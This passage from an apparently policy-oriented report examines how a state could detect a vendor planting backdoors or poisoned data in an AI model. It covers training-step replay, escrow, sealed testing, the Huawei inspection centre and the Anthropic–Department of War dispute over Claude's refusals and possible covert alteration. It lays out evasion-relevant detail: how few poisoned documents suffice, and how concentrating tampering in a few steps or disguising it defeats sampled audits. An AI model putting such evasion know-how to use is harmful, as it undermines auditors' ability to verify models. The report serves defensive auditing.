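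*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) presents Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method developed to catch a dishonest employee by checking training while it is under way. After each step, the auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer and repeats the step with the declared data, updating only the last layers. This can be three times faster than the original step. The auditor then compares the resulting final-layer weights with the trainer's and rejects the step if the distance between them exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

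Seddik and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In three of them, the distance rose clearly once 10% of the examples in a step were poisoned. In the fourth, it rose clearly only at 50%, although checking a few more layers helped. The method also detected extra training steps hidden by the trainer. It needs identical hardware, and it becomes less reliable when the auditor replays several steps in a row, because the frozen layers increasingly differ from the trainer's.

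A 10% threshold leaves an attacker plenty of room to tamper undetected. A typical step in Open-1B's training covered about 3,500 documents, so a single poisoned document would be about 0.03% of the step, and a method that tolerates small differences could easily miss it. An exact replay would detect it because changing even one document changes the hash of the result.

### How many segments to replay

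Even an exact replay catches only the tampering in the segments that the auditor picks. Suppose a training record has 1,000 segments, the vendor altered ten of them, and the auditor replays 100 at random. The first altered segment has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being left out. If it is, the second has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on. The chance of missing all ten is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35,

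so the auditor has about a 65% chance of catching at least one. If the vendor altered only one segment, the chance is 10%.

| Segments altered, out of 1,000 | 100 replayed | 300 replayed | 500 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore works well against a trainer who cheats often, for example by skipping a tenth of the work to save money, but poorly against an attacker who needs to tamper only once.

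Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching an altered step by concentrating on steps with unusual records. In test runs they quadrupled the size of the adjustments in some steps, and 60% of those steps were among the most unusual 15%. When they skipped updates instead, only one in 15 of the affected steps was in that group. They also compared guided audits with purely random ones, using their knowledge of the tampering to set sample sizes that gave both the same chance of picking an altered step. The guided audit took 49 to 67% less time for the enlarged adjustments, but 38% more for the skipped updates. An attacker would try to make altered steps look ordinary, so the ministry should still choose many of its segments purely at random.

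Liu and Sharma built a system that replays some training updates on the trainer's own machines during the run. After every update, it also records a fingerprint of the weights that would almost certainly reveal a change to even a few of them between updates. On a model with 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to the training time while replaying 1% of the updates. It almost always detected undeclared data in amounts that earlier research had found large enough to poison a model.

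In those tests the undeclared data was spread evenly over the run. If 250 updates each contain one undeclared document, replaying 1% of all updates catches at least one about 92% of the time. If all 250 documents are in one update, the chance falls to 1%. The practical version of the system also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised recording program on the trainer's own computers. That assumption may be reasonable for academics who want to prove that their results are genuine, but it is a weak basis for trusting a vendor that a state might be helping.

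Random sampling works least well for the final stages of training. A vendor that wants to alter a model for one ministry will probably start with the finished common model and fine-tune it briefly. If the alteration takes five steps, replaying 1% of the run at random has about a 5% chance of catching it. There is also no later training that might weaken the hidden behaviour. Short stages take little time to repeat, as the six-minute run shows, so the auditor should replay every short final fine-tuning stage in full and use sampling only for the long initial training. The auditor should also confirm that the first stage started from the published common model and that the last produced the weights the ministry received.

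Reinforcement learning may be an obstacle. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model learns from scores given to its own answers, so a replay has to reproduce both the answers and the scores. Reinforcement learning can also take far more computation than fine-tuning on written examples. Seddik and colleagues list it among the procedures on which their method still needs testing, and the exact replays by Xia and colleagues and by Gensyn did not include it.

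### What a cryptographic proof certifies

A vendor that will not show its data or weights to an auditor could, in principle, supply a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the declared training procedure. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it covers. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image network. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training used would take more than two years, and each Open-1B step involved far more computation than a step of the image network.

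Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving the model's test score rather than how it was trained, though they call the result a proof of training. The auditor first chooses a way of scoring the model, such as how well it predicts the next word. The vendor then commits to its weights by publishing a kind of hash. The auditor sends the test texts only after this commitment. The vendor runs the model on them, reports the score, and proves that the committed weights produced it.

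The proof certifies one score for one fixed set of weights, on texts the vendor had not seen when it fixed the weights. It does not cover the training data or any training step. Like an attested audit, it misses a backdoor whose trigger is not in the texts. The vendor also sees the texts, so the ministry could not test the model on secret cables.

Liang and colleagues took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. They timed the operations separately, so a complete proof would take longer. The method could still help a ministry whose vendor refuses to release the weights, because it prevents the vendor from taking the test with one model and later claiming the score for another.

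A cheaper option is for the vendor to train the model inside a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that signs the hashes of the code, the data and the resulting weights. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have shown this only for small models and for fine-tuning. Like any attestation, it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

### A faithful repeat of poisoned training

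Even a perfect replay cannot show that the data was harmless. If the vendor put poisoned documents in the declared data, an auditor who repeats the run will train the same backdoor into the same weights, and every hash will match. In simulated audits by Xia and colleagues, replay caught none of the poison that the trainer had openly included in the agreed data. Wheeler's method has the same limitation.

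In Anthropic's experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though larger models normally train on more text. In Open-1B's collection of 332 million documents, 250 would be less than one in a million.

Banerjee and Aarne take this as a sign that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. Their worry is reasonable, but it depends on extrapolating to much larger models. The backdoor in Anthropic's experiment was also simple, making a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. Teaching a model to leave a convincing flaw in the code of one cable system might take more examples.

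Replay does prevent a dishonest vendor from showing auditors a clean dataset and training on a different one. The vendor has to leave any poisoned data in the declared dataset, where an auditor might find it.

### What a data audit can find

Banerjee and Aarne divide data auditing into filtering the data for suspicious content and recording which data the developer used and where it came from.

Reading a sample of the training data will probably miss rare poisoned documents. If 250 of 332 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of including even one. Zingg and colleagues consider the data of leading models too large to search in enough depth, even with automated tools. But cost is becoming less of an obstacle. If a small AI model can read a million tokens for ten cents, it could read all 450 billion tokens of Open-1B's data for about $45,000.

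Recognising poisoned documents is harder. If the AI reader wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, it would raise about 332,000 false alarms and at most 250 correct ones. Some poisoned documents would also look harmless. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which models learned a hidden behaviour even though the planted text never appeared word for word in the data. An attacker who knows how the developer filters its data can design documents that pass the filter.

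Unlike a general auditor, the ministry knows which names matter to it, so it can search the training data for its internal projects, its cable system and the layout of its letterhead, none of which should appear often in public text. It should search its own copy of the data, since asking the vendor to do it would reveal the search terms. This search would miss a trigger that combines ordinary words.

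The final fine-tuning data deserves the closest attention. A vendor might adapt a model for diplomatic work with a few thousand examples, which several officials could read in full within weeks. They could ask why one example praises a particular government, or why the code in another lacks a login check. If the auditor has replayed the fine-tuning exactly, the officials also know that these were the examples the vendor used.

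Records of where training data came from are most useful after an incident. The certificates that Liu and Sharma's system produces let a verifier check whether a particular document was used in training. If researchers find a poisoned web page, the ministry could learn within hours whether its model had trained on it. Tracing the page to its author would be harder, and Zingg and colleagues note that a developer caught with poisoned data can plausibly blame whoever put it on the internet.

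They also suggest limiting the developer's control over the data. The developer would publish a hash of a large collection of documents, and a public source of random numbers would then determine which ones it trained on and in what order. A dishonest developer would have to add more poisoned documents to be sure that enough were selected, and that would make them easier to find. Nobody has yet shown how well this works or whether it would make the model worse.

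### What fully open models solve

A fully open model is one whose developer publishes the weights, all or most of the training data, and the code for training and testing. Zingg and colleagues list the American OLMo and Pythia, the Swiss Apertus and the French Lucie-7B as examples. Most models that people call open, including those from Alibaba and DeepSeek, come with the weights but not the training data.

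If the developer publishes the model's weights, the ministry can check and run its own copy, which the developer cannot later withdraw. If the developer also publishes the training data and code, outsiders can search the data for poisoned examples, check whether its order was manipulated, and retrain parts of the model to see whether the results are roughly right.

However, for nearly all of these models, outsiders still cannot confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. A developer could train on 250 extra documents and leave them out of the release. Open-1B allows outsiders to make this check, but it is a small model and performs worse than others of its size. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of fully open models must still place significant trust in the developer, unlike users of well-reviewed open-source software.

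The published data may also be less complete than it appears. Some developers release a list of web addresses instead of the text, and page owners can change the content later. Others train partly on text that a closed model wrote. Apertus's developers, for instance, used AI-generated answers in its final training and had another AI model score some of them. Experiments have shown that a model trained on another's outputs can inherit its traits, although the DeepSeek model's political censorship did not carry over in CTGT's test.

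Openness also helps attackers, who can study the weights and filters to prepare attacks, and no quick and reliable method exists for repairing a model once an attack succeeds. A ministry worried about a targeted alteration may still be better off with an open model, because it can take the same version as everyone else and do the final fine-tuning itself, with its own examples and on its own machines. A hostile developer would then have to plant its trigger in the copy that everyone receives, without knowing how the ministry's fine-tuning would affect it.

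## Escrow and government inspection centres

A ministry that buys a closed model usually does not have the weights or the training record, so it cannot scan the model or replay its training. Escrow would place a copy with a third party. An inspection centre would let experts the ministry trusts examine the vendor's secrets at a site the vendor accepts. Both arrangements have been used for ordinary software.

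### How software escrow works

Software escrow mainly protects customers whose supplier goes out of business. Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on a program from a small company. If the company goes bankrupt, the bank can still run the program, but it cannot fix faults without the source code. The bank and the company therefore sign an agreement with an escrow agent. The company deposits the source code with the agent, along with the tools and instructions for compiling it, and updates the deposit with each major release.

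The agreement lists the events that entitle the bank to the deposit, typically the company's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the program. The bank tells the agent that one of these has happened, and the agent gives the company a fixed period to object. If the company objects, an arbitrator usually decides. If the code is released, the bank may use it to maintain its own system, but not to sell a rival product.

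Deposits often turn out to be incomplete, so agents offer several levels of checking. At the cheapest level, the agent confirms only that the files are present and can be opened. At the most thorough level, it compiles the code and tests the result against the program the bank uses.

Ordinary escrow would help a ministry whose AI vendor collapsed, but it would do little about a targeted alteration, because the escrow agent keeps the deposit sealed while the vendor stays in business and meets its obligations. The ministry would need a holder with the right to use the deposit throughout the contract.

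### What a model deposit would need to contain

| Material | What the holder could do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the version in use | Match their hash with the ministry's files or with attestation from the vendor's servers; run the model and compare its answers with those the ministry saved |
| Earlier versions | Audit them again when better methods appear; find out when a suspicious behaviour began |
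| Serving software, filters and system prompts | Find out whether a change to an answer came from outside the weights |
| Training record | Replay stages of the training; check whether a poisoned document was in the data |

Earlier versions matter because a model's work can remain in use after the model is withdrawn. Microsoft announced its backdoor scanner in February 2026. If the ministry's vendor had withdrawn a model in 2025, nobody could scan it unless someone had kept the weights, yet the code it wrote might still be running in the cable system. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later audit possible, but only if the vendor cooperates.

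A deposit would also protect evidence. In Athens, Vodafone removed the rogue software and lost log data before investigators could use either. If the ministry found a flaw that looked planted in code from a hosted model, the holder could give the deposited model the same request, with the same system prompt and sampling seed. If the flaw appeared again, investigators could start looking for a trigger in the weights. If it did not, they would ask whether the vendor had run something other than the deposited model.

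Storage is a minor expense. Gensyn saved about 810 copies of the weights while training Open-1B. The same number of copies of a model with 70 billion weights would take up about 113 terabytes and fit on six large hard drives. An exact replay also needs the running averages from training, so a full record could be several times larger.

The holder has to check the deposit on arrival, because otherwise a vendor that deposited the wrong file, by accident or on purpose, might not be questioned about it for years. The holder should also compare the deposit's hash with the one published to all customers, in case the vendor deposited a model altered for the ministry.

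### The Huawei centre at Banbury

Britain has the best-documented experience of inspecting a foreign vendor's proprietary code. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risk of using its equipment without excluding the company. Huawei had won a place in a major upgrade of BT's network in 2004 and then sold equipment to most of the other large British operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015).

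Huawei owned and fully funded the centre. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, sponsored the security clearances of the staff, who needed the same level of vetting as intelligence officers. The managing director in the early years had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. Huawei paid the employees, but their primary obligation was to give GCHQ assurance about security.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called for GCHQ to play a stronger part in supervising the centre. The government responded by creating an oversight board in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei and the telecoms operators. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre. The board's first report concluded that the centre had met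 its obligations and that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated".

The centre examined 27 products in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019, when it had about 40 staff. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report.

### Six years to match one product

To show that the source code they had read produced the software in the telephone network, the inspectors had to compile the code themselves and get the same binary file that the operators had installed. They called this binary equivalence, and reproducible builds make it easy to test.

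The first attempt, in 2011, failed. Huawei staff in China had been sending Banbury only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to supply all of the code and finished resending it in 2017. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

The complete code still did not compile to a consistent result. Huawei studied four products from different parts of its range and found that its build process was not repeatable for any of them. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report says that "significant effort from all sides" had produced only one product with a repeatable build, which no British operator had yet installed. The board said it could offer only limited assurance because it could not trace the code that inspectors had examined to the software in use.

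By the end of 2019 the centre had confirmed a match for eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed this in its *Annual Report 2020* (2020) but noted that Huawei was still producing the matches as a special project for Britain, not as a normal result of its build process. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, doubted that the matches would continue.

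Each product came in several versions, which multiplied the centre's work. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on inspections in other countries.

The matching software was also badly written. The inspectors found old components, unsafe programming and evidence that Huawei's developers were ignoring the company's own rules. In one case Huawei introduced another major problem while repairing a set of critical vulnerabilities. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but said that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. The 2020 report again gave only limited assurance, and attributed even that largely to the centre's knowledge of what was wrong with the equipment.

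Huawei's ownership of the centre also hampered its work. The trade sanctions that the United States imposed on Huawei's British company in 2019 also covered the centre and delayed its purchases of testing equipment. Huawei moved the centre to a new company in November 2020. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre requested that year came late. A contractual matter also restricted which products the NCSC could choose to inspect, and the board considered this restriction unacceptable.

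American sanctions, rather than inspection, led the British government to decide to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks. Further sanctions in 2020 forced Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some new products. The government then set the end of 2027 as the deadline for removal. Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024) records a minister's statement that a legal direction of October 2022 gave telecoms companies twelve requirements for removing Huawei.

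Public reporting on Huawei's equipment ended before the equipment had been removed. According to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, the annual reports stopped after 2021, reportedly on a minister's decision, while work at Banbury continued. The government later closed the oversight board, citing "stronger departmental governance arrangements" as its replacement, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

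### Source-code viewing at Microsoft and Kaspersky

Microsoft has let governments read the source code of Windows since 2003, and it later opened secure reading rooms in several countries. China joined in the first year but still barred Windows 8 from new central government computers in 2014. Microsoft opened a reading room in Beijing two years later. Access to the code helped keep the two sides talking, but it did not guarantee that China would trust the product.

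Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first inspection centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove its software. Visitors could read the source code and compile it to check that it matched the released program, which reading alone could not show. The US Commerce Department still banned sales of the software in 2024 because of the Russian government's power over the company. Inspecting the code could not have resolved that concern, because Kaspersky could send customers a different update the next day.

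### What inspectors could do with weights

Inspectors at Banbury spent years trying to confirm that the source code they examined matched the software Huawei deployed. The same check would take minutes with a model's weights, because weights are not compiled before use and inspectors can compare the hash of the file they examined with the hash of the file in service. The nearest equivalent to compiling is compression, which a vendor can make repeatable much more easily than Huawei could repair its build process. The software that serves the model is still ordinary code, and inspectors could face all the problems with it that they faced with Huawei's.

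Matching hashes would also let countries share inspection findings. If inspectors in France and Brazil have examined files with identical hashes, each can use the other's findings. Banbury's inspectors could not do this because they had no proof that other countries received the same base station.

Inspectors would learn almost nothing from reading the weights, however, and every method of searching a model misses some hidden behaviour. They could probably give only limited assurance again. The inspectors at Banbury could read the code, but for years they could not confirm that it was the code running in the network. With a model, inspectors could confirm that the weights they examined were the ones in use, but they could not tell from those weights how the model would behave.

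A model inspection centre should therefore concentrate on the training record, much of which people can read. Huawei made only partial deliveries to the inspectors at Banbury, who discovered the gap when they tried to rebuild the product. An AI vendor could similarly hand over most of its training data and leave out the 250 documents used to alter the model. To detect the omission, inspectors would need to replay the training, which is realistic for the final stages but seldom for the whole run.

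### Theft, trade secrets and frequent releases

The vendor's most serious objection to escrow is the risk of theft. A rival who stole Huawei's source code would still have had to build the equipment, but anyone who steals a model's weights can run them on rented machines the same day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years, and suggests keeping them in a small number of physical locations. Escrow would add another location, and the escrow holder would be an attractive target, particularly if it held deposits from several vendors.

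A government and a vendor might both accept a sealed facility. The centre at Banbury moved in 2018 to a building that British security teams assessed as secure enough for its work and that Huawei's headquarters accredited to hold all of the company's source code. A centre for inspecting AI models could work similarly, with machines that have no outside connection and staff who can take out written findings but no files.

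Sealed hardware can supplement the locked building. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what they believe is the first test of a closed commercial model in which neither side saw the other's secrets. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the test went like this:

1. One party started a protected area on an Nvidia H100 GPU server in Google's cloud.
2. Google and the evaluators each checked the attestation, to confirm which software was running.
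3. Google sent in the weights and the evaluators sent in their test questions, both over encrypted connections.
4. The software ran only code that both sides had approved.
5. The evaluators received the overall scores, and the protected area was then shut down for good.

Either side could hide parts of its code. The software allowed the hidden parts to use only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. Trask and colleagues reported a slowdown of under 5%.

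This method would let the ministry test a closed model with real cables and project names without showing them to the vendor. The ministry should also ask for the signed evidence to include the hash of the weights, so that it can later check that the model it uses is the one it tested. In Google's test, however, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so a ministry that suspected Google would want the machine somewhere else. The vendor also faces a risk that auditors will extract the weights, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says it is unclear how well such methods would prevent this.

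The training record contains trade secrets that would show a competitor how to build the model. To protect them, the vendor could encrypt the record and split the key so that no single party can open it. Suppose the key is the number 7. A program picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the vendor the point (1, 10), the ministry (2, 13) and the holder (3, 16). One point alone fits a line for every possible key, so it reveals nothing about the key. Any two parties can combine their points to work out the line and find the key, which is the value of *y* at *x* = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

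This arrangement would let the ministry and the holder open the record after an incident even if the vendor refused. The vendor would probably prefer a rule that always requires its own share, but it could then block an investigation into itself. The arrangement depends heavily on finding a holder that the vendor trusts not to side with the ministry too easily. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) observe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that a third party acceptable to both sides is hard to find and often too expensive. The ministry should also check who owns the holder, since Crypto AG's customers were reassured that the company was Swiss when US and West German intelligence secretly owned it.

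Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no escrow holder. The vendor publishes a kind of hash of its data and weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on the data produced the weights. It can later answer audit questions with further proofs, without disclosing the data or weights. This would stop the vendor from altering the record after an incident, but the vendor could still refuse to answer or lose the files, and the proofs are still too slow to be practical for large models.

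Frequent releases make it impractical to inspect every version of a model, but a vendor could still deposit each one in escrow. The NCSC wanted Banbury to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. A vendor might release several new versions in that period, so a centre working at Banbury's pace would often finish its report after the version it inspected had been replaced. Depositing a version takes little more than an automatic upload. The escrow holder could audit major releases immediately and keep minor ones in case a question arose.

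### Who holds closed weights today

There seems to be no publicly known case of a government or independent agent holding a closed commercial model in escrow. In the nearest cases, governments obtained a model to use it. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Los Alamos might be able to examine the weights, but it belongs to the US government, which already has legal power over OpenAI.

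American officials have also sought access to models for testing. In June, Moon (2026) wrote in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* that the government wanted to review Meta's models. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the White House releases the framework, other governments cannot tell whether American testers are meant to receive weights or only to use the models.

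Outside evaluators rarely get copies of a model's weights. Trask and colleagues report that some evaluators receive weights for particular safety tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights just so the evaluator could keep its test questions secret.

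Proposals are also scarce. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes something fairly close, a public trust that would supply training data and then check that developers deployed the model they had trained on it. If a developer rented computers, the trust would send a hash of the model's weights to the company that owned them, which would compare it with the hash of the model about to be deployed. If the developer used its own computers, the trust would need access to the weights, perhaps in encrypted form. According to the paper, the trust could do little if only the developer had the weights.

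Sealed testing has advanced further. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute used GPT-2, a small and long outdated model, and five rows of test data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) judged in January that the technique would have to become much more efficient to work for the leading models. Google's test later that year used a light commercial product that ran on a single GPU. The largest models need many GPUs working together, so a test on that scale would better show what a ministry could ask for.

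### A state with little bargaining power

Huawei paid for the centre at Banbury to keep selling to several large British operators. A country of two million people, whose government might buy a few thousand accounts, cannot expect an AI company to build it a secure facility and pay 40 experts to work there. Even a willing vendor may not be free to agree. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A vendor under that kind of control might need permission to deposit its weights abroad.

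Small states could share an escrow holder and an inspection centre. Sharing would suit models better than it suited telecoms equipment, because one audit would cover every member whose model had the same hash. Small states could also ask a larger state to inspect for them. In 2015 the Banbury centre had two arrangements to evaluate equipment for other countries, both approved by Huawei and the British government.

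Relying on a larger state's inspection centre is also risky because that state may learn of flaws first. Banbury normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but the NCSC could delay giving Huawei the details of a nationally significant flaw. It did so in 2019 while British operators protected themselves. That was reasonable for Britain, but a foreign ministry using the same product would have been exposed for longer, and it would have had to trust that an intelligence agency with early knowledge of the flaw was not using it. States that share a centre should agree that all of them receive each finding at the same time.

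Singapore's experience is more encouraging. Its AI safety institute took part in the Google test, using a private set of prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The test assessed safety and did not search for backdoors, and Singapore is richer and technically stronger than most small states. But Singapore obtained a confidential test of a closed model without holding the weights or funding a centre, and another government could reasonably ask for the same.

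A small state that cannot get such terms can still choose a model with published weights. It can download the files, keep every version and hire its own auditors without anyone's permission. It may have to accept a less capable model, and it would still lack the training record unless the developer published that too.

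## Updates, contract terms and who does the checking

An audit covers one version of a model, and vendors replace their models often. The contract determines who decides when to install a new version, who may test it first and what the vendor has to disclose. In 2026 the US Department of War (the government's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) fought the AI company Anthropic over related questions in two federal courts. The department argued that Anthropic might covertly alter its model against the military. Nobody has shown that the company did so, but the dispute seems to be the closest courts have come to the problem of a targeted alteration.

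### What the department and Anthropic disagreed about

Anthropic's model is called Claude. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work, so it was openly buying something different from the commercial product. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes three kinds of limit on what Claude does:

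- Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, which can lead it to refuse a request.
- Software around the commercial model watches for harmful use and sometimes intervenes. In Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.
- A usage policy in the contract forbids certain uses. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it on the department and cannot see how the department uses the model.

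The department's version of the policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

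Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused the day before. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". The department made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws.

Its reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that new versions could contain changes the department had not approved, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. As evidence of the company's attitude, he cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic's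 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The department's concern applies even if Anthropic was not planning sabotage, because an army that builds a model into its systems needs it to work under pressure, and Anthropic had said there were lawful orders it did not want its product to carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from an advocacy group that backed the department in court, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, which a company planning covert sabotage would not be expected to do.

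Anthropic replied that its role ended when it handed over the model, and that it could not then see the department's requests, change the weights or shut the model down. In April it told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and that the department could test each model before using it. The government offered no evidence against this account and changed its own argument. On 17 March Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The department's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance".

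That later claim is much more plausible technically, but it undermines the demand that started the dispute, because a promise to allow all lawful uses would not stop a vendor from secretly altering the next version. Lin concluded from the government's argument that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation just by accepting the department's terms.

### Two courts, two definitions

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, which goes a long way to explaining why the courts reached opposite results.

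| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same acts, plus extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
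| Outcome | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Lin read the first law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the department could still choose another vendor.

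Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had stopped Claude from performing some tasks for government users. The argument about the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

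Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes more of the reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what a company does, not why. It answered the kill-switch point by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber". It also accepted that the department could make a clean break instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It saw "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

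Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in a list with "sabotage". In her view, a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions does not fit that meaning. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading fits the problem of covert alteration better. Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading the government could call almost any vendor a risk. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of competitors' models. But the majority was right that the safety of an installed version is little evidence of the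 safety of the next one.

Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version and tests it first. Her point about control over installation is persuasive, but her point about testing depends on how good the tests are. They compare the model's answers to realistic prompts with earlier results and with human answers. Auditors using more thorough methods have failed to find loyalties that researchers planted. Lin could reasonably rely on the tests because the government submitted no evidence that they were inadequate, but a ministry should not take her ruling as a technical finding that they work.

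On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's words suggested a different purpose. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

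### Which checks could have settled the facts

The department could have checked whether Anthropic could reach the installed model. Its engineers, working with the cloud companies that host Claude Gov, could have listed every outside connection and administrator account on the machines. They could also have compared the hash of the weights in use with the hash of the version the department approved, or asked for attestation from the cloud company's hardware. These checks would probably have taken days or weeks. Lin found that the risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if the department had asked. The same checks should cover the cloud company, which can switch the model off because it runs the machines.

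The department could also have measured how often Claude refuses military work, because refusals are visible. Testing the model on a few thousand tasks, drawn at random from those the department expected to give it, would have shown whether refusals were common. The best-documented complaint about refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, so it is weak evidence about Claude Gov.

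Finding out whether the current version contained hidden behaviour would have been much harder. The department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. A more demanding audit could have compared Claude Gov's weights with the commercial model's, replayed Claude Gov's final training stages and run paired tests, though some doubt would have remained even if the results were clean.

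No test of the current version could show what Anthropic might do to a future one. For that, the department needed control over updates.

### Why every update reopens the matter

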